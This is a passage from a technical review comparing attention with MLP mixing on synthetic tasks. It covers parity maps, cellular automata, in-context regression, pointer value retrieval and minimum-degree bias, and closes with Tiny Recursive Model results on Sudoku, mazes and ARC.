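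To use larger images, Tolstikhin and colleagues enlarged the mixing weight matrices and trained the network further. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of patches. They also quadrupled the number of hidden units, so the mixing weights in each layer of the mid-sized Mixer would rise from about 150,000 to 2.4 million. At the start of the extra training, four copies of the old MLP each process a quarter of the image, with no mixing between quarters. The network has to learn to mix between quarters by training on the larger images, so its results on them don't measure length generalisation.

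### Fixed patterns and repeated rules

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a Mixer with a Transformer on two artificial tasks that call for opposite kinds of sharing.

In the linear map task, the network predicts 16 output bits from 16 random input bits. Each output bit is the parity of a few input bits, usually three, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, the first output bit might depend on input bits 2, 5 and 11. The researchers choose these positions at random for each output bit before training and then keep them fixed.

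The one-layer Transformer learned in sudden jumps separated by long periods without progress. In one jump the researchers examined, two heads together found the right input positions for a single output. Parity makes this search hard because a network that reads only two of the three relevant bits can do no better than guess. When Baherwani and colleagues added the correct pattern to the attention scores, the network learned almost at once, so the hard part was finding the positions, not computing the parity. More heads also helped, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task in 10,000 steps.

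MLP-Mixer learned the linear map about ten times faster than the Transformer, and its advantage was clearest when each output depended on more bits. With 32 input bits, the Mixer still made progress, while the Transformer and five recurrent or similar designs made none.

This is probably because a Mixer has separate weights for each input and output position. The positions to read never depend on the bit values, so training can adjust those weights directly. The Transformer must produce 16 unrelated patterns from position encodings and matrices that all the outputs share, so a change that helps one output may disturb another.

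The other task uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The network predicts one row after another. In the main version there are four colours, 16 rows and 256 possible lookup tables. Each sequence uses one of these tables, which the network has to work out from the earlier rows.

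Here the Mixer did worse than the Transformer. Baherwani and colleagues think this is because the Mixer must learn the same three-cell pattern separately at every position. With rows of 64 cells, for example, a sequence has 960 predictable cells. A Transformer can use all 960 to train one set of matrices, while a Mixer uses each one to train the weights for a different position.

The Mixer may also do worse because it can't search by content. One way to predict a cell is to find an earlier place with the same three colours and copy what came next, which requires such a search. The experiment doesn't separate this limitation from the lack of sharing across positions. Finding the local pattern was itself a serious obstacle, at least for the Transformer. With rows of 512 cells, the Transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps, but adding the correct pattern to its attention scores let it start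 learning after about 100.

Both comparisons measure how fast training error falls, not systematic generalisation. To test generalisation on the linear map, one could remove every training input in which bits 2 and 5 are both 1, then test the network on only those inputs. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that their tasks use patterns based on position, and that patterns based on content may behave differently.

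Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested search by content more directly. They replaced attention with random mixing weights that stayed fixed during training, so this network could learn less than a Mixer. It matched a Transformer on adding ten-digit numbers and on checking whether brackets balance. In a retrieval task, the input listed up to 30 pairs of symbols and then repeated the first symbol of one pair. The network had to give that symbol's partner. The Transformer scored 100%, while the network with fixed mixing scored 11%, no better than picking one of the listed partners at random.

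A third network used attention with its query and key matrices frozen at their random starting values, and it scored 97%. Its attention weights still depended on the tokens, which seems to matter more for retrieval than training those matrices.

### Learning from examples in the input

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that Mixers can learn in context, meaning they can solve a new task from examples given in the input, without changing any parameters. They found the same for plain MLPs that read the whole input as one long vector, although researchers often treat in-context learning as a special ability of attention.

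In the regression task, each input contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = xᵢ · β plus noise, followed by a new x whose y the network must predict. The vector β changes with every input, so the network must infer it from the pairs. With enough computation, Transformers, Mixers and plain MLPs all came close to the lowest possible error. The plain MLP failed when the input had more than 26 examples, but the Mixer stayed near the optimum even with very long inputs. On a classification task with eight examples, all three networks again did about equally well.

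These results are consistent with the failure on retrieval. Every example has a fixed place in the input and the question always comes last, so a network can learn a separate comparison for each place. Training also used an unlimited supply of new inputs, which favours networks with weak inductive biases. The test values of β came from the same distribution as the training values, so in this report's terms the networks solved new examples of a familiar kind.

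Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, found an important limit. Plain MLPs improved when they trained on more tasks, but not when each input contained more examples. Transformers improved in both cases. The researchers then gave the MLP some extra inputs computed by a very simple kind of attention with no learned weights. For regression, one such input is

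Σᵢ (x · xᵢ) yᵢ

where x is the new point. This adds up the known answers, each weighted by how well its xᵢ matches x. With such inputs, the MLP also improved with more examples. Attention therefore provides a useful comparison that a plain MLP has trouble learning, although the Mixer's results on long inputs suggest that other designs can learn it.

Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, proved that large enough MLPs can also approximate any continuous function of the examples and the question. They conclude that the Transformer's advantage must come from how it learns rather than from what it can represent. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) adds that, under certain assumptions, the error of MLP classifiers can fall at the best possible rate.

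### "Same or different" with unseen symbols

Tong and Pehlevan also tested whether an MLP can judge if two symbols are the same when neither appeared in training. An earlier proof had ruled this out for networks in which every symbol has its own input slot. An unseen symbol's slot is always zero during training, so its weights are never trained. Tong and Pehlevan avoided this by giving each symbol a random vector, so that new symbols use the same inputs as old ones. They trained the MLP on half the symbols and tested it on the rest. It did clearly better than chance with more than about 500 symbols in total, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,000.

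Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, describe a solution that needs only four hidden units. For symbol vectors z and z′, it computes

f = |sum(z + z′)| − ρ |sum(z − z′)|

where "sum" adds up the entries of a vector, and answers "same" if f is positive. For identical symbols the second term is zero, so the answer is correct. For two different random symbols, f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94% when ρ is 10.

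Whether the network learned such a solution depended on how much its hidden features changed during training, which the researchers controlled through the output scale and the learning rate. When the features changed a lot, the MLP learned the rule from few symbols, however long the vectors were. It needed many more symbols if the features hardly changed, and the number could grow with the square of the vector length. The same architecture can thus learn a general rule or rely on similarity to its training examples, depending on settings that researchers often don't examine when they compare architectures.

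## Attention and MLP mixing compared on pointer value retrieval

In pointer value retrieval, one part of the input determines which other part a network has to read. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task and used it to compare plain MLPs, Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The Mixer needed less training data than the other networks, even though its mixing weights are fixed and the position to read keeps changing. However, it did worst in several later tests on inputs that the training data left out.

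### Using one digit to find another

The input is a sequence of eleven digits, and the first digit is the pointer. A pointer of 0 selects the second digit, a pointer of 1 the third, and so on up to 9, which selects the last. For example:

3 8 1 4 7 5 2 9 0 6 2

The pointer is 3, so the answer is the fifth digit, 7. Changing the pointer to 6 changes the answer to 9, the eighth digit. Changing any of the nine digits that the pointer doesn't select has no effect.

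Using one value to find another in this way is called indirection. The task isolates indirection by removing most other difficulties. The input always has the same length, the pointer is always in the same place, and the answer is a single digit. The model outputs the digit itself, not its position as a pointer network would.

In harder versions, the pointer selects a window of one digit and the m digits after it. The answer is the last digit of their sum. With m = 2, the window in the example is 7, 5, 2, which adds up to 14, so the answer is 4.

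Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each version by its noise sensitivity. They wrote the digits in binary and calculated how often small random changes to the input alter the answer:

NS(f) = P(f(x) ≠ f(y))

where x is a random string of bits and y is a copy of x in which each bit has flipped with a small probability δ. If f is the parity of w bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), this equals (1 − (1 − 2δ)^w)/2. With δ = 0.05, the answer changes 5% of the time for one bit and about 14% of the time for three. When noise sensitivity is high, very similar inputs often have different answers, so a network can't do well by copying the answer of the most similar training example.

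Noise sensitivity rises steadily with window size when the answer is a sum, but not when it is the most common digit. When the answer is the smallest digit, larger windows make the task easier, since the smallest of many digits is usually close to 0. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues later proved in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) that plain MLPs of reasonable size can't learn extremely noise-sensitive functions in a reasonable number of training steps if the input also contains enough irrelevant bits.

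In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues fixed the pointer at 0, so the network always had to read the same window. The Mixer then needed up to several orders of magnitude fewer examples. Learning ten windows separately should take only about ten times as much data as learning one, so much of the difficulty seems to come from using the pointer.

### How much data each architecture needs

With small training sets, the plain MLP fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new sequences. Its test accuracy jumped once the training set was large enough, and larger windows required more data. Doubling its width made little difference. The Transformer learned the harder versions from much less data than the MLP, and the Mixer needed even less. The Transformer and the Mixer each had about 8.4 to 8.5 million parameters, so the gap between them isn't due to size.

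The Mixer reached 100% test accuracy with about 5 × 10^(m+3) training examples. The number of possible combinations of pointer and window is 10^(m+2).

| Extra digits in the window (m) | Combinations of pointer and window | Training examples for the Mixer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 5 million |
| 4 | 1 million | 50 million |

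This rule is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues report that some Mixers generalised well with five extra digits after 5 million examples, although the rule gives 500 million. Some Mixers failed to learn the hardest versions at all, and the researchers left out runs with training accuracy below 20%. The plain MLP learned the version with three extra digits from 10 million examples, but had trouble fitting training sets of that size or larger.

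The training and test sequences came from the same distribution, so this comparison measures sample efficiency. In every row of the table, each combination of pointer and window appears about 50 times in training, with different digits around it. A network could therefore get every test sequence right by memorising the answer to each combination and ignoring the other digits.

The Mixer's advantage probably comes from the fixed layout, in which the pointer and each window always occupy the same positions. A Mixer also learned faster than a Transformer in Baherwani and colleagues' linear map task, where the positions to read never change.

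*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trained small Transformers on a similar lookup task. They learned it at every input size, but those trained on inputs of up to 32 tokens handled longer ones only with certain architectural choices.

### Held-out digits and held-out windows

Zhang and colleagues also tested held-out combinations, but these tests did not compare attention with MLP mixing. One test used pictures of four handwritten digits in a 2 × 2 grid, with the pointer in the top left. Each row of the table shows which position a pointer selects and which digits never appeared there in training.

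| Pointer | Position to read | Digits held out from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | top right | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4–6 | bottom left | 4, 5, 6 |
| 7–9 | bottom right | 7, 8, 9, 0 |

The test pictures had only held-out digits in these three positions. Every digit and every pointer still occurred in training, so a network that had learned to recognise digits anywhere and follow the pointer would have answered correctly.

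VGG and ResNet, two convolutional networks that apply small filters across the whole image, both reached 100% on new pictures when trained without the restriction. With the restriction, they still reached 100% on the training pictures, but on the held-out pairs they scored below the 10% expected from guessing.

When the pointer is 0, the answer is the top-right digit, which was never 1, 2 or 3 in training. The networks learned this pattern and gave those three answers very low scores whenever the pointer was 0, but in the test the correct answer was always one of the three. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected a similar problem in RefEx, where green squares appeared in training only as distractors.

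The other test used digit sequences with windows of two or three digits. For windows of three, the selected window never contained 0, 1, 2 in the training data and always did in the test sequences. In the strictest version, the researchers held out all six orders of these digits. They report that networks scored 100% on the held-out windows whenever training succeeded.

We can learn little about attention or MLP mixing from this result, because Zhang and colleagues do not name the architecture that produced these scores. The learning curves they show for the test come from plain MLPs.

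With windows of three digits, the paper excludes runs with a training accuracy below 60%. But it also describes excluding "slow learners", and elsewhere it reports that some slow learners fit the training data perfectly and still generalise poorly. If runs like these were excluded too, the 100% would partly reflect the selection.

The sequence test is also much milder than the picture test. It removes at most six of the 1,000 possible windows, all with the answer 3, which lowers the share of windows with that answer from 10% to about 9.5%. The remaining windows therefore give the network no evidence that 3 is wrong for a particular pointer, which was the mistake in the picture test.

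### The lowest-degree function that fits

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied how a network behaves on a region of the input space excluded from training. They call success there generalisation on the unseen. Their inputs are bits that are 1 or −1. Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different bits, and the function's degree is the number of bits in the largest product.

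Suppose the target function is x₀x₁, which is 1 if the two bits are equal and −1 if they differ. The training data contains every pair except (−1, −1).

| x₀ | x₁ | Target, x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | training |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | training |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | held out |

Both functions fit the training data, but the target has degree 2 and the alternative has degree 1. Transformers trained on this task with 13 irrelevant bits added to the input learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, so they got the held-out pair wrong.

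Every function of the two bits that fits the training rows has the form

(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + α x₀x₁

where α shows how much of the target the network has learned. On the held-out pair this equals −3 + 4α, which has the correct sign only if α is greater than 0.75. In experiments with three target functions, including this one, α or its equivalent was close to zero for Transformers. Plain MLPs had a weaker preference for low degree and learned a mixture of the two functions.

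More precisely, the preference applies to the whole sum. A network replaces each product with lower-degree terms wherever the training data allows. This gives a unique function, which Abbe and colleagues call the minimum-degree interpolator.

The preference for low-degree functions can also explain some failures of length generalisation. Suppose a network is trained to compute the product of 15 bits, but only on inputs with at most six −1s, where the number of −1s is treated as the length. A function of degree 6 or less fits all of these inputs, so a network with this preference will learn that function instead of the full product. When the researchers trained an MLP on inputs with fewer −1s, it learned less of the full product and more of the low-degree terms.

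### Results by architecture

Abbe and colleagues (2022) compared a plain MLP, a Transformer and a Mixer on pointer value retrieval with bits (1 or −1) instead of digits. In the larger tests, four pointer bits selected one of 16 overlapping windows. The researchers fixed one non-pointer bit at 1 during training and let it vary in the test. The training examples still had −1 at other positions, so, as in the picture test, only the combination of value and position was new.

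If a network tends to learn low-degree functions, it should ignore the bit that is fixed at 1 during training, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Its error should then equal the bit's influence, which for answers of 1 or −1 is the probability that flipping the bit changes the answer. With parity over windows of three bits, each bit belongs to three of the 16 windows, and flipping it always changes their parity, so its influence is 3/16, or 0.1875. The errors below are half the average squared difference from the correct answer.

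| Rule for the window | Influence of the fixed bit | MLP | Transformer | Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of 2 bits | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Majority of 4 bits | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The MLP and the Transformer did about as well as networks that ignore the fixed bit, so they hadn't learned to treat it like the other bits. The Mixer's error was nearly twice as large. Abbe and colleagues link this to its weaker preference for low-degree functions.

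A weaker bias towards low-degree functions can make the error larger, as a small example shows. Suppose the correct answer is x₁, and x₂ is always 1 in training. A network biased towards low degree learns x₁, which is correct. A network without this bias may learn ½x₁ + ½x₁x₂, which is 0 whenever x₂ is −1. In pointer value retrieval, most windows don't contain the fixed bit, so the correct output usually doesn't depend on it.

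The Mixer did not do worse in every test. In one set of tests with three pointer bits, all three architectures had errors close to the influence. On a different function, a sum of products of increasing length, the Mixer and the Transformer both had errors above the influence, and only the MLP's error was close to it.

The Mixer thus needed the least data when training and test inputs came from the same distribution, but often had the largest error when part of the input space was missing. The later of the two comparisons also used bits instead of digits, and its Transformer and Mixer had 12 layers instead of four.

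A preference for short descriptions might work better than a preference for low degree. Suppose one pointer bit chooses between two windows, and the answer is the parity of the chosen window. If a bit that belongs only to the first window is fixed, a low-degree learner uses a different rule for each window. The correct solution uses the same rule for both, so its description is shorter even though its degree is higher.

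### Where the theory stops

Abbe and colleagues proved the preference for low degree only for networks much simpler than Transformers. The most general proof covers random features models, which have one hidden layer of fixed random weights and trainable output weights. With d input bits, the average squared coefficient of a product of k bits in a random feature shrinks like 1/d^k, so expressing high-degree products requires large output weights. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, and the resulting function approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as d grows. The proof assumes a suitable non-linear function and a target that depends on a small, fixed number of bits. The other proofs cover linear networks with one bit fixed in training.

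The evidence for Transformers is experimental and has exceptions. A Transformer learned almost the correct function when the target was a four-bit product, one bit was fixed and the input had no irrelevant bits. When the researchers added a few irrelevant bits, it learned the low-degree solution instead. Transformers with no position encodings and a mask hiding later tokens also learned about half of the correct two-bit product in two of the eight placements tested, and close to none of it in most of the others.

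*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) found that the preference is often weaker when inputs can take more than two values. The results on bits may therefore not carry over to the original task with ten digits.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, bound the error of small Transformers on functions made of a few low-degree products. One term in the bound grows with the number of products and the cube of their degree. But they assume that training finds a solution at least as simple, in a particular sense, as one they construct by hand. The bound also covers only new examples from the training distribution, not examples from an unseen region.

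*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised Transformers are biased towards low-sensitivity functions, whose output seldom changes when a single input bit flips. In its experiments, this bias persisted after training.

Such preferences can help or hinder learning. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) shows that a preference for low-degree functions can help networks exploit hidden structure when a few underlying variables determine many observed bits. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that a preference for low-sensitivity functions makes it harder for Transformers to learn some functions from noisy inputs.

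### Changing the preference

Abbe and colleagues added a penalty to the training error whenever shuffling the input bits changed the network's output. When the target was a sum of 15 three-bit products, with one combination of values held out, the penalty cut a Transformer's error on the unseen inputs from 8.14 to 0.95. It works because the target has a related symmetry, so choosing the penalty requires some knowledge of the target.

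Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, instead changed the attention step by adding a table of adjustable numbers to the attention scores. These numbers were initially set to favour the interactions each task needs. The results below are for inputs from the unseen region.

| Task | Standard Transformer | Same pattern in the initial query and key weights | With the added table |
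|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three bits | 60% | 64–70% | 100% |
| Sum of three-bit products | 4% | 0–59% | 99% |

The middle column covers two ways to initialise the query and key weights so that attention starts with the desired pattern. Training often erased this pattern, but the separate table preserved it.

These results show that Transformers can get unseen inputs right when their architecture favours the intended function. But Ma and colleagues designed a different table for each task, using their knowledge of which bits interact. This would be harder for pointer value retrieval, because the table is the same for every input but the digits that matter change with the pointer.

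## Attention and MLP mixing compared on Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

In pointer value retrieval, the Mixer learned from the least data but often had the largest error when part of the input space was missing. On larger grid puzzles, the better kind of mixing depends on the puzzle. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) compares two versions of a small network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), one that mixes positions with self-attention and one with an MLP. The MLP version solved more Sudokus but no mazes, and it did worse on ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which each task has its own rule.

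### Revising a draft answer

TRM writes a complete answer and then revises it many times. It keeps three vectors for each cell of the grid: x for the puzzle, y for the current draft answer and z for its working. A single two-layer network f updates the last two:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

TRM runs this cycle three times and then produces a draft answer. These three cycles make up one round, which applies f 21 times, equivalent to 42 layers. TRM runs up to 16 rounds, each starting from the previous round's y and z, so an answer can pass through 672 layers that reuse the parameters of just two layers.

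Training compares the draft with the correct answer after every round and adjusts the parameters each time, a method called deep supervision. The network also learns to predict whether its draft is correct, so that training can move on to another puzzle early. At test time, the network uses all 16 rounds.

A later draft can undo an earlier one. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, followed a TRM through 32 drafts of a Sudoku. The value in one cell switched repeatedly between 2 and 6, and was once 3, before it stopped changing.

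TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced earlier in 2025. HRM has two four-layer Transformers with 27 million parameters in total. One updates often and the other rarely, by analogy with fast and slow processes in the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC benchmarks, found that this hierarchy raised HRM's accuracy on ARC only from 35.7% to 39.0%, while deep supervision raised it from 19% to 39%.

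### Where each kind of mixing does better

A Sudoku or maze counts as solved only if every cell is correct. On ARC, the network gets two attempts at each test grid.

| Benchmark | Cells in the grid | TRM with attention | TRM with MLP mixing | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 81 | 74.7% | 87.4% | 55.0% |
| Maze-Hard | 900 | 85.3% | 0.0% | 74.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | up to 900 | 44.6% | 29.6% | 40.3% |
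| ARC-AGI-2 | up to 900 | 7.8% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau says the reversal is "probably" due to inductive biases and to the MLP having too much capacity on large grids, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

The parameter counts fit the second half of the conjecture. Attention's matrices don't grow with the grid, so the attention version of TRM has 7 million parameters on every task. A table with one weight for each pair of cells has 6,561 weights for a Sudoku and 810,000 for a 30 × 30 grid. TRM's mixing MLP is larger than one such table, and the whole MLP version grows from 5 million parameters on Sudoku to 19 million on the larger grids. The maze benchmark has only 1,000 mazes for training those parameters.

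The inductive biases probably matter because the cells relevant to each other are fixed in some puzzles and vary in others. In Sudoku, each cell has to differ from the same 20 others in every puzzle (eight in its row, eight in its column and four more in its box), so a fixed mixer can store these links in its weights. In a maze, the relevant cells depend on where the walls are, and in ARC they depend on the rule. Solving a maze also requires repeating the same local step from one open cell to the next. An MLP has to learn that step separately at each position, as in Baherwani and colleagues' cellular automata.

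Attention can learn Sudoku's constraints too. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a looped Transformer on 3.8 million Sudokus. Its attention weights were diffuse at the first step, but by the tenth they had formed blocks that matched the rows, columns and boxes, and one head had specialised in columns. The Transformer had to learn this pattern through its queries, keys and position encodings, whereas an MLP can adjust each link between cells directly.

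The benchmarks differ in both grid size and kind of constraint, so they can't show which matters more. Testing the attention and MLP versions on 9 × 9 mazes and on larger Sudokus would help to separate the two effects.

The scoring also makes large grids harder, because every cell must be right for a puzzle to count as solved. If a network got each cell right 99.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve 67% of 81-cell puzzles but only 1% of 900-cell puzzles. Real errors aren't independent, but the MLP version may still have learned something about paths despite scoring 0% on mazes. Jim, Kolawole and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?*, found that some heavily compressed TRMs still got most cells right without completing any puzzles.

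### How well the results replicate

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, compared the two versions again while testing a third kind of mixing, Mamba-2, a recurrent design that carries a running summary through the cells in one direction. They kept TRM's attention or MLP mixing after two Mamba-2 steps so that information could still travel both ways.

Others have tested the original versions on Sudoku. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) evaluates three sets of publicly available trained weights, two with attention and one with an MLP.

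| Sudoku comparison | Attention | MLP mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Wang and Reid | 72.2% | 87.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | 72.0% | 84.1% |
| Jim and colleagues | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* | 59.2% and 53.1% | 74.4% |

The MLP version is ahead every time, by 1.5 to about 21 points. Some of this variation may come from when training stopped. The public weights in the last row were saved after 21,700, 65,100 and 16,275 training steps respectively. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained the MLP version twice. Its accuracy on test puzzles peaked at about 88% and then fell, to 70.0% in one run and 84.6% in the other, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising.

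The maze scores are less reliable. Wang and Reid's attention version solved 60.8% of mazes, well below the published 85.3%, and their hybrid with attention solved 80.6%. Accuracy swung between 6% and 85% from one training checkpoint to another, so the hybrid's lead may be luck. Both versions with MLP mixing scored 0%. On Sudoku, adding Mamba-2 lowered accuracy with either kind of mixing, to 66.5% with attention and 84.2% with an MLP.

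Glass and colleagues found a fault in the maze training data that may explain some of the trouble. TRM's code makes extra training examples by rotating and reflecting each maze along with its solution. But many mazes have several shortest paths, and only the one the dataset's search procedure found first counts as correct. If that procedure tries up before right, for example, a reflected solution may show a path that the procedure would not have found first. Training on these inconsistent answers cut the attention version's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. When the researchers recalculated the path for each transformed maze, its accuracy reached 94.5% at its best checkpoints.

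They corrected the data only for networks with attention, so it is unclear whether the MLP version would still score 0%. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by making mazes with only one shortest path. TRM with attention solved 44.9% of these, and HRM solved 0.3%.

### What repeating the layers adds

Both versions of TRM apply the same two layers repeatedly. Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters on Sudoku by starting with an ordinary network and adding TRM's features one at a time. All the networks below use MLP mixing, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

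| Network | Parameters | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 separate layers | 105.6 million | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| Two layers applied 21 times | 5 million | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| 16 rounds, with a parameter update after each | 5 million | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| Separate vectors for draft and working | 5 million | 99.3% | 76.5% |
| Learned stopping in training | 5 million | 82.2% | 84.8% |

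The first two networks do the same amount of calculation and fit the training puzzles about equally well, yet one solves over twelve times as many new puzzles, so the difference comes from their inductive biases. A likely reason is that Sudoku needs the same deductions at different stages. If eight of the nine digits are ruled out for a cell, the ninth must go there, whether early or late in the solution. A network with separate layers has to learn this deduction again at each depth, as in Kohli and colleagues' experiment with two-step questions.

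Fewer parameters may also help by making memorisation harder. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion works by reducing overfitting but has no theory to support this. Small size is not enough, since a network of only four separate layers solved 1.8% of the test puzzles. None of the networks with separate layers solved any mazes.

Sharing layers is not enough for generalisation either. When Sapunov's looped Transformer was trained on 1,000 Sudokus, as TRM is, it learned them almost perfectly but solved only 6–8% of new ones. How a network is trained can matter more than how it mixes positions. TRM's Sudoku score rose by 30.9 points when gradients passed through a whole cycle of updates instead of only the last step, and by 12.7 points when an MLP replaced attention.

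Glass and colleagues' own network, STRM, replaces the draft and the working with a single vector for each cell. Some entries of the vector change quickly and others slowly, and the network reads the answer only from the slow ones. With MLP mixing, STRM solved 91.2% of Sudokus at the end of training, and its score did not decline late in training as TRM's did. With attention, it roughly matched TRM on mazes and scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers made every entry change at full speed, the Sudoku score fell to 55.0%, although the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles.

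Repeated computation at test time matters most for Sudoku. When Jim and colleagues cut TRM's computation on ARC-AGI-1 to one sixth, its score only fell from 36.0% to 35.75%. On Sudoku, accuracy kept rising as they added cycles.

### More rounds and more starting points

Huang and colleagues view TRM's repeated updates as a process that should settle into a stable state. If the stable states are correct answers, running it for longer should help. To make these states easier to reach, they started each puzzle from random vectors during training and added a little noise at every step. At test time they ran more rounds, tried many random starting points for each puzzle, and kept the answer from the run whose vectors were changing least at the end.

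| Sudoku-Extreme | Attention | MLP mixing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TRM-style training | 72.0% | 84.1% | 12.1 points |
| Random starts and noise in training | 74.7% | 86.4% | 11.7 points |
| More computation at test time as well | 95.9% | 99.8% | 3.9 points |

The extra computation narrows the gap in percentage points but increases the ratio of failures. The attention version fails on 1.8 times as many puzzles as the MLP version under ordinary training, and about 20 times as many with the extra computation. A network with attention can therefore solve very hard Sudokus, but the MLP version still comes closer to solving them all.

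For the MLP version, increasing the number of rounds from 16 to 64 raised accuracy from 86.4% to 93.0%, and also trying 128 starting points raised it to 99.8%. The two changes together take 512 times as much computation as a single run of 16 rounds. Most of that computation is unnecessary for most puzzles. On a sample of 2,048 Sudokus, a network allowed 1,024 rounds scored 96.1%. When it could stop as soon as it predicted that its answer was correct, it scored 95.3% and used 59 rounds on average.

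The network trained with at most 16 rounds but can keep improving an answer for many more. The grid stays the same size, so this is not length generalisation.

### New puzzles and new rules

The Sudoku and maze benchmarks test models on new puzzles of the same kind they were trained on. Every Sudoku has the same rules and the same 81 cells, and the test mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes. Neither benchmark deliberately holds out any combination of parts from training.

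The training data also supplies some knowledge that might otherwise need to be built into the architecture. Each of the 1,000 training Sudokus appears in 1,000 shuffled versions, made for example by swapping every 3 with every 7. These versions train the network to treat digits as interchangeable, a property that equivariance would guarantee. The shuffling would also undermine a simple test of recombination. If researchers removed every puzzle with a 7 in the middle cell before shuffling, some of the shuffled puzzles would still have a 7 there.

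ARC comes closer to testing recombination. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to measure how well a system learns new rules from very few examples. Each task shows two or three pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, a rule might move each blue shape down until it meets another shape. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the tasks assume only basic knowledge, such as what counts as an object and what a rotation is. ARC-AGI-2 tasks require more steps and more rules at once, and people take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with about 30 seconds for a task in the first version.

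An ARC solver may need to combine familiar concepts in new ways, but nobody has recorded which combinations ARC's training tasks contain. Researchers can list these combinations for COGS and for ARC-like synthetic tasks, such as those used to test axial pointer networks.

TRM learns a separate vector for each task by training on that task's example pairs, rather than inferring the rule just by reading them. This training includes the example pairs of the evaluation tasks but not their test answers. TRM also trains on 1,000 versions of each task with the colours changed or the grids rotated, reflected or shifted. To answer, it solves all these versions, reverses the changes in the results and chooses the most common ones.

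The vote improves the score considerably. Without it, Jim and colleagues measured 36.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for one set of trained weights and 29.5% for TRM's official weights, compared with the published 44.6%. Wang and Reid found that the correct answer was among the attention version's candidates for 65.5% of test grids, but among the top two for only 43.9%. Adding Mamba-2 made the candidates more varied and raised these figures to 69.8% and 45.9%.

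Training on the test tasks' examples may account for more of the score than recursion does. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small Transformer from scratch on the same kind of data, again with a learned vector for each puzzle. The model generates its answer one token at a time instead of revising a complete answer, and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM.

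### ARC scores in late 2026

TRM's ARC scores are useful for comparing small networks but are far below the best results. When TRM appeared in October 2025, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 4.9% for Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December 2026, other systems had scored around 90%, even with limited hardware and no internet access.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the competition's hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The entry uses a language model with 176 billion parameters, about 25,000 times as many as TRM, to write and test a program for each task. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so the score can't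 be attributed to one architectural feature.

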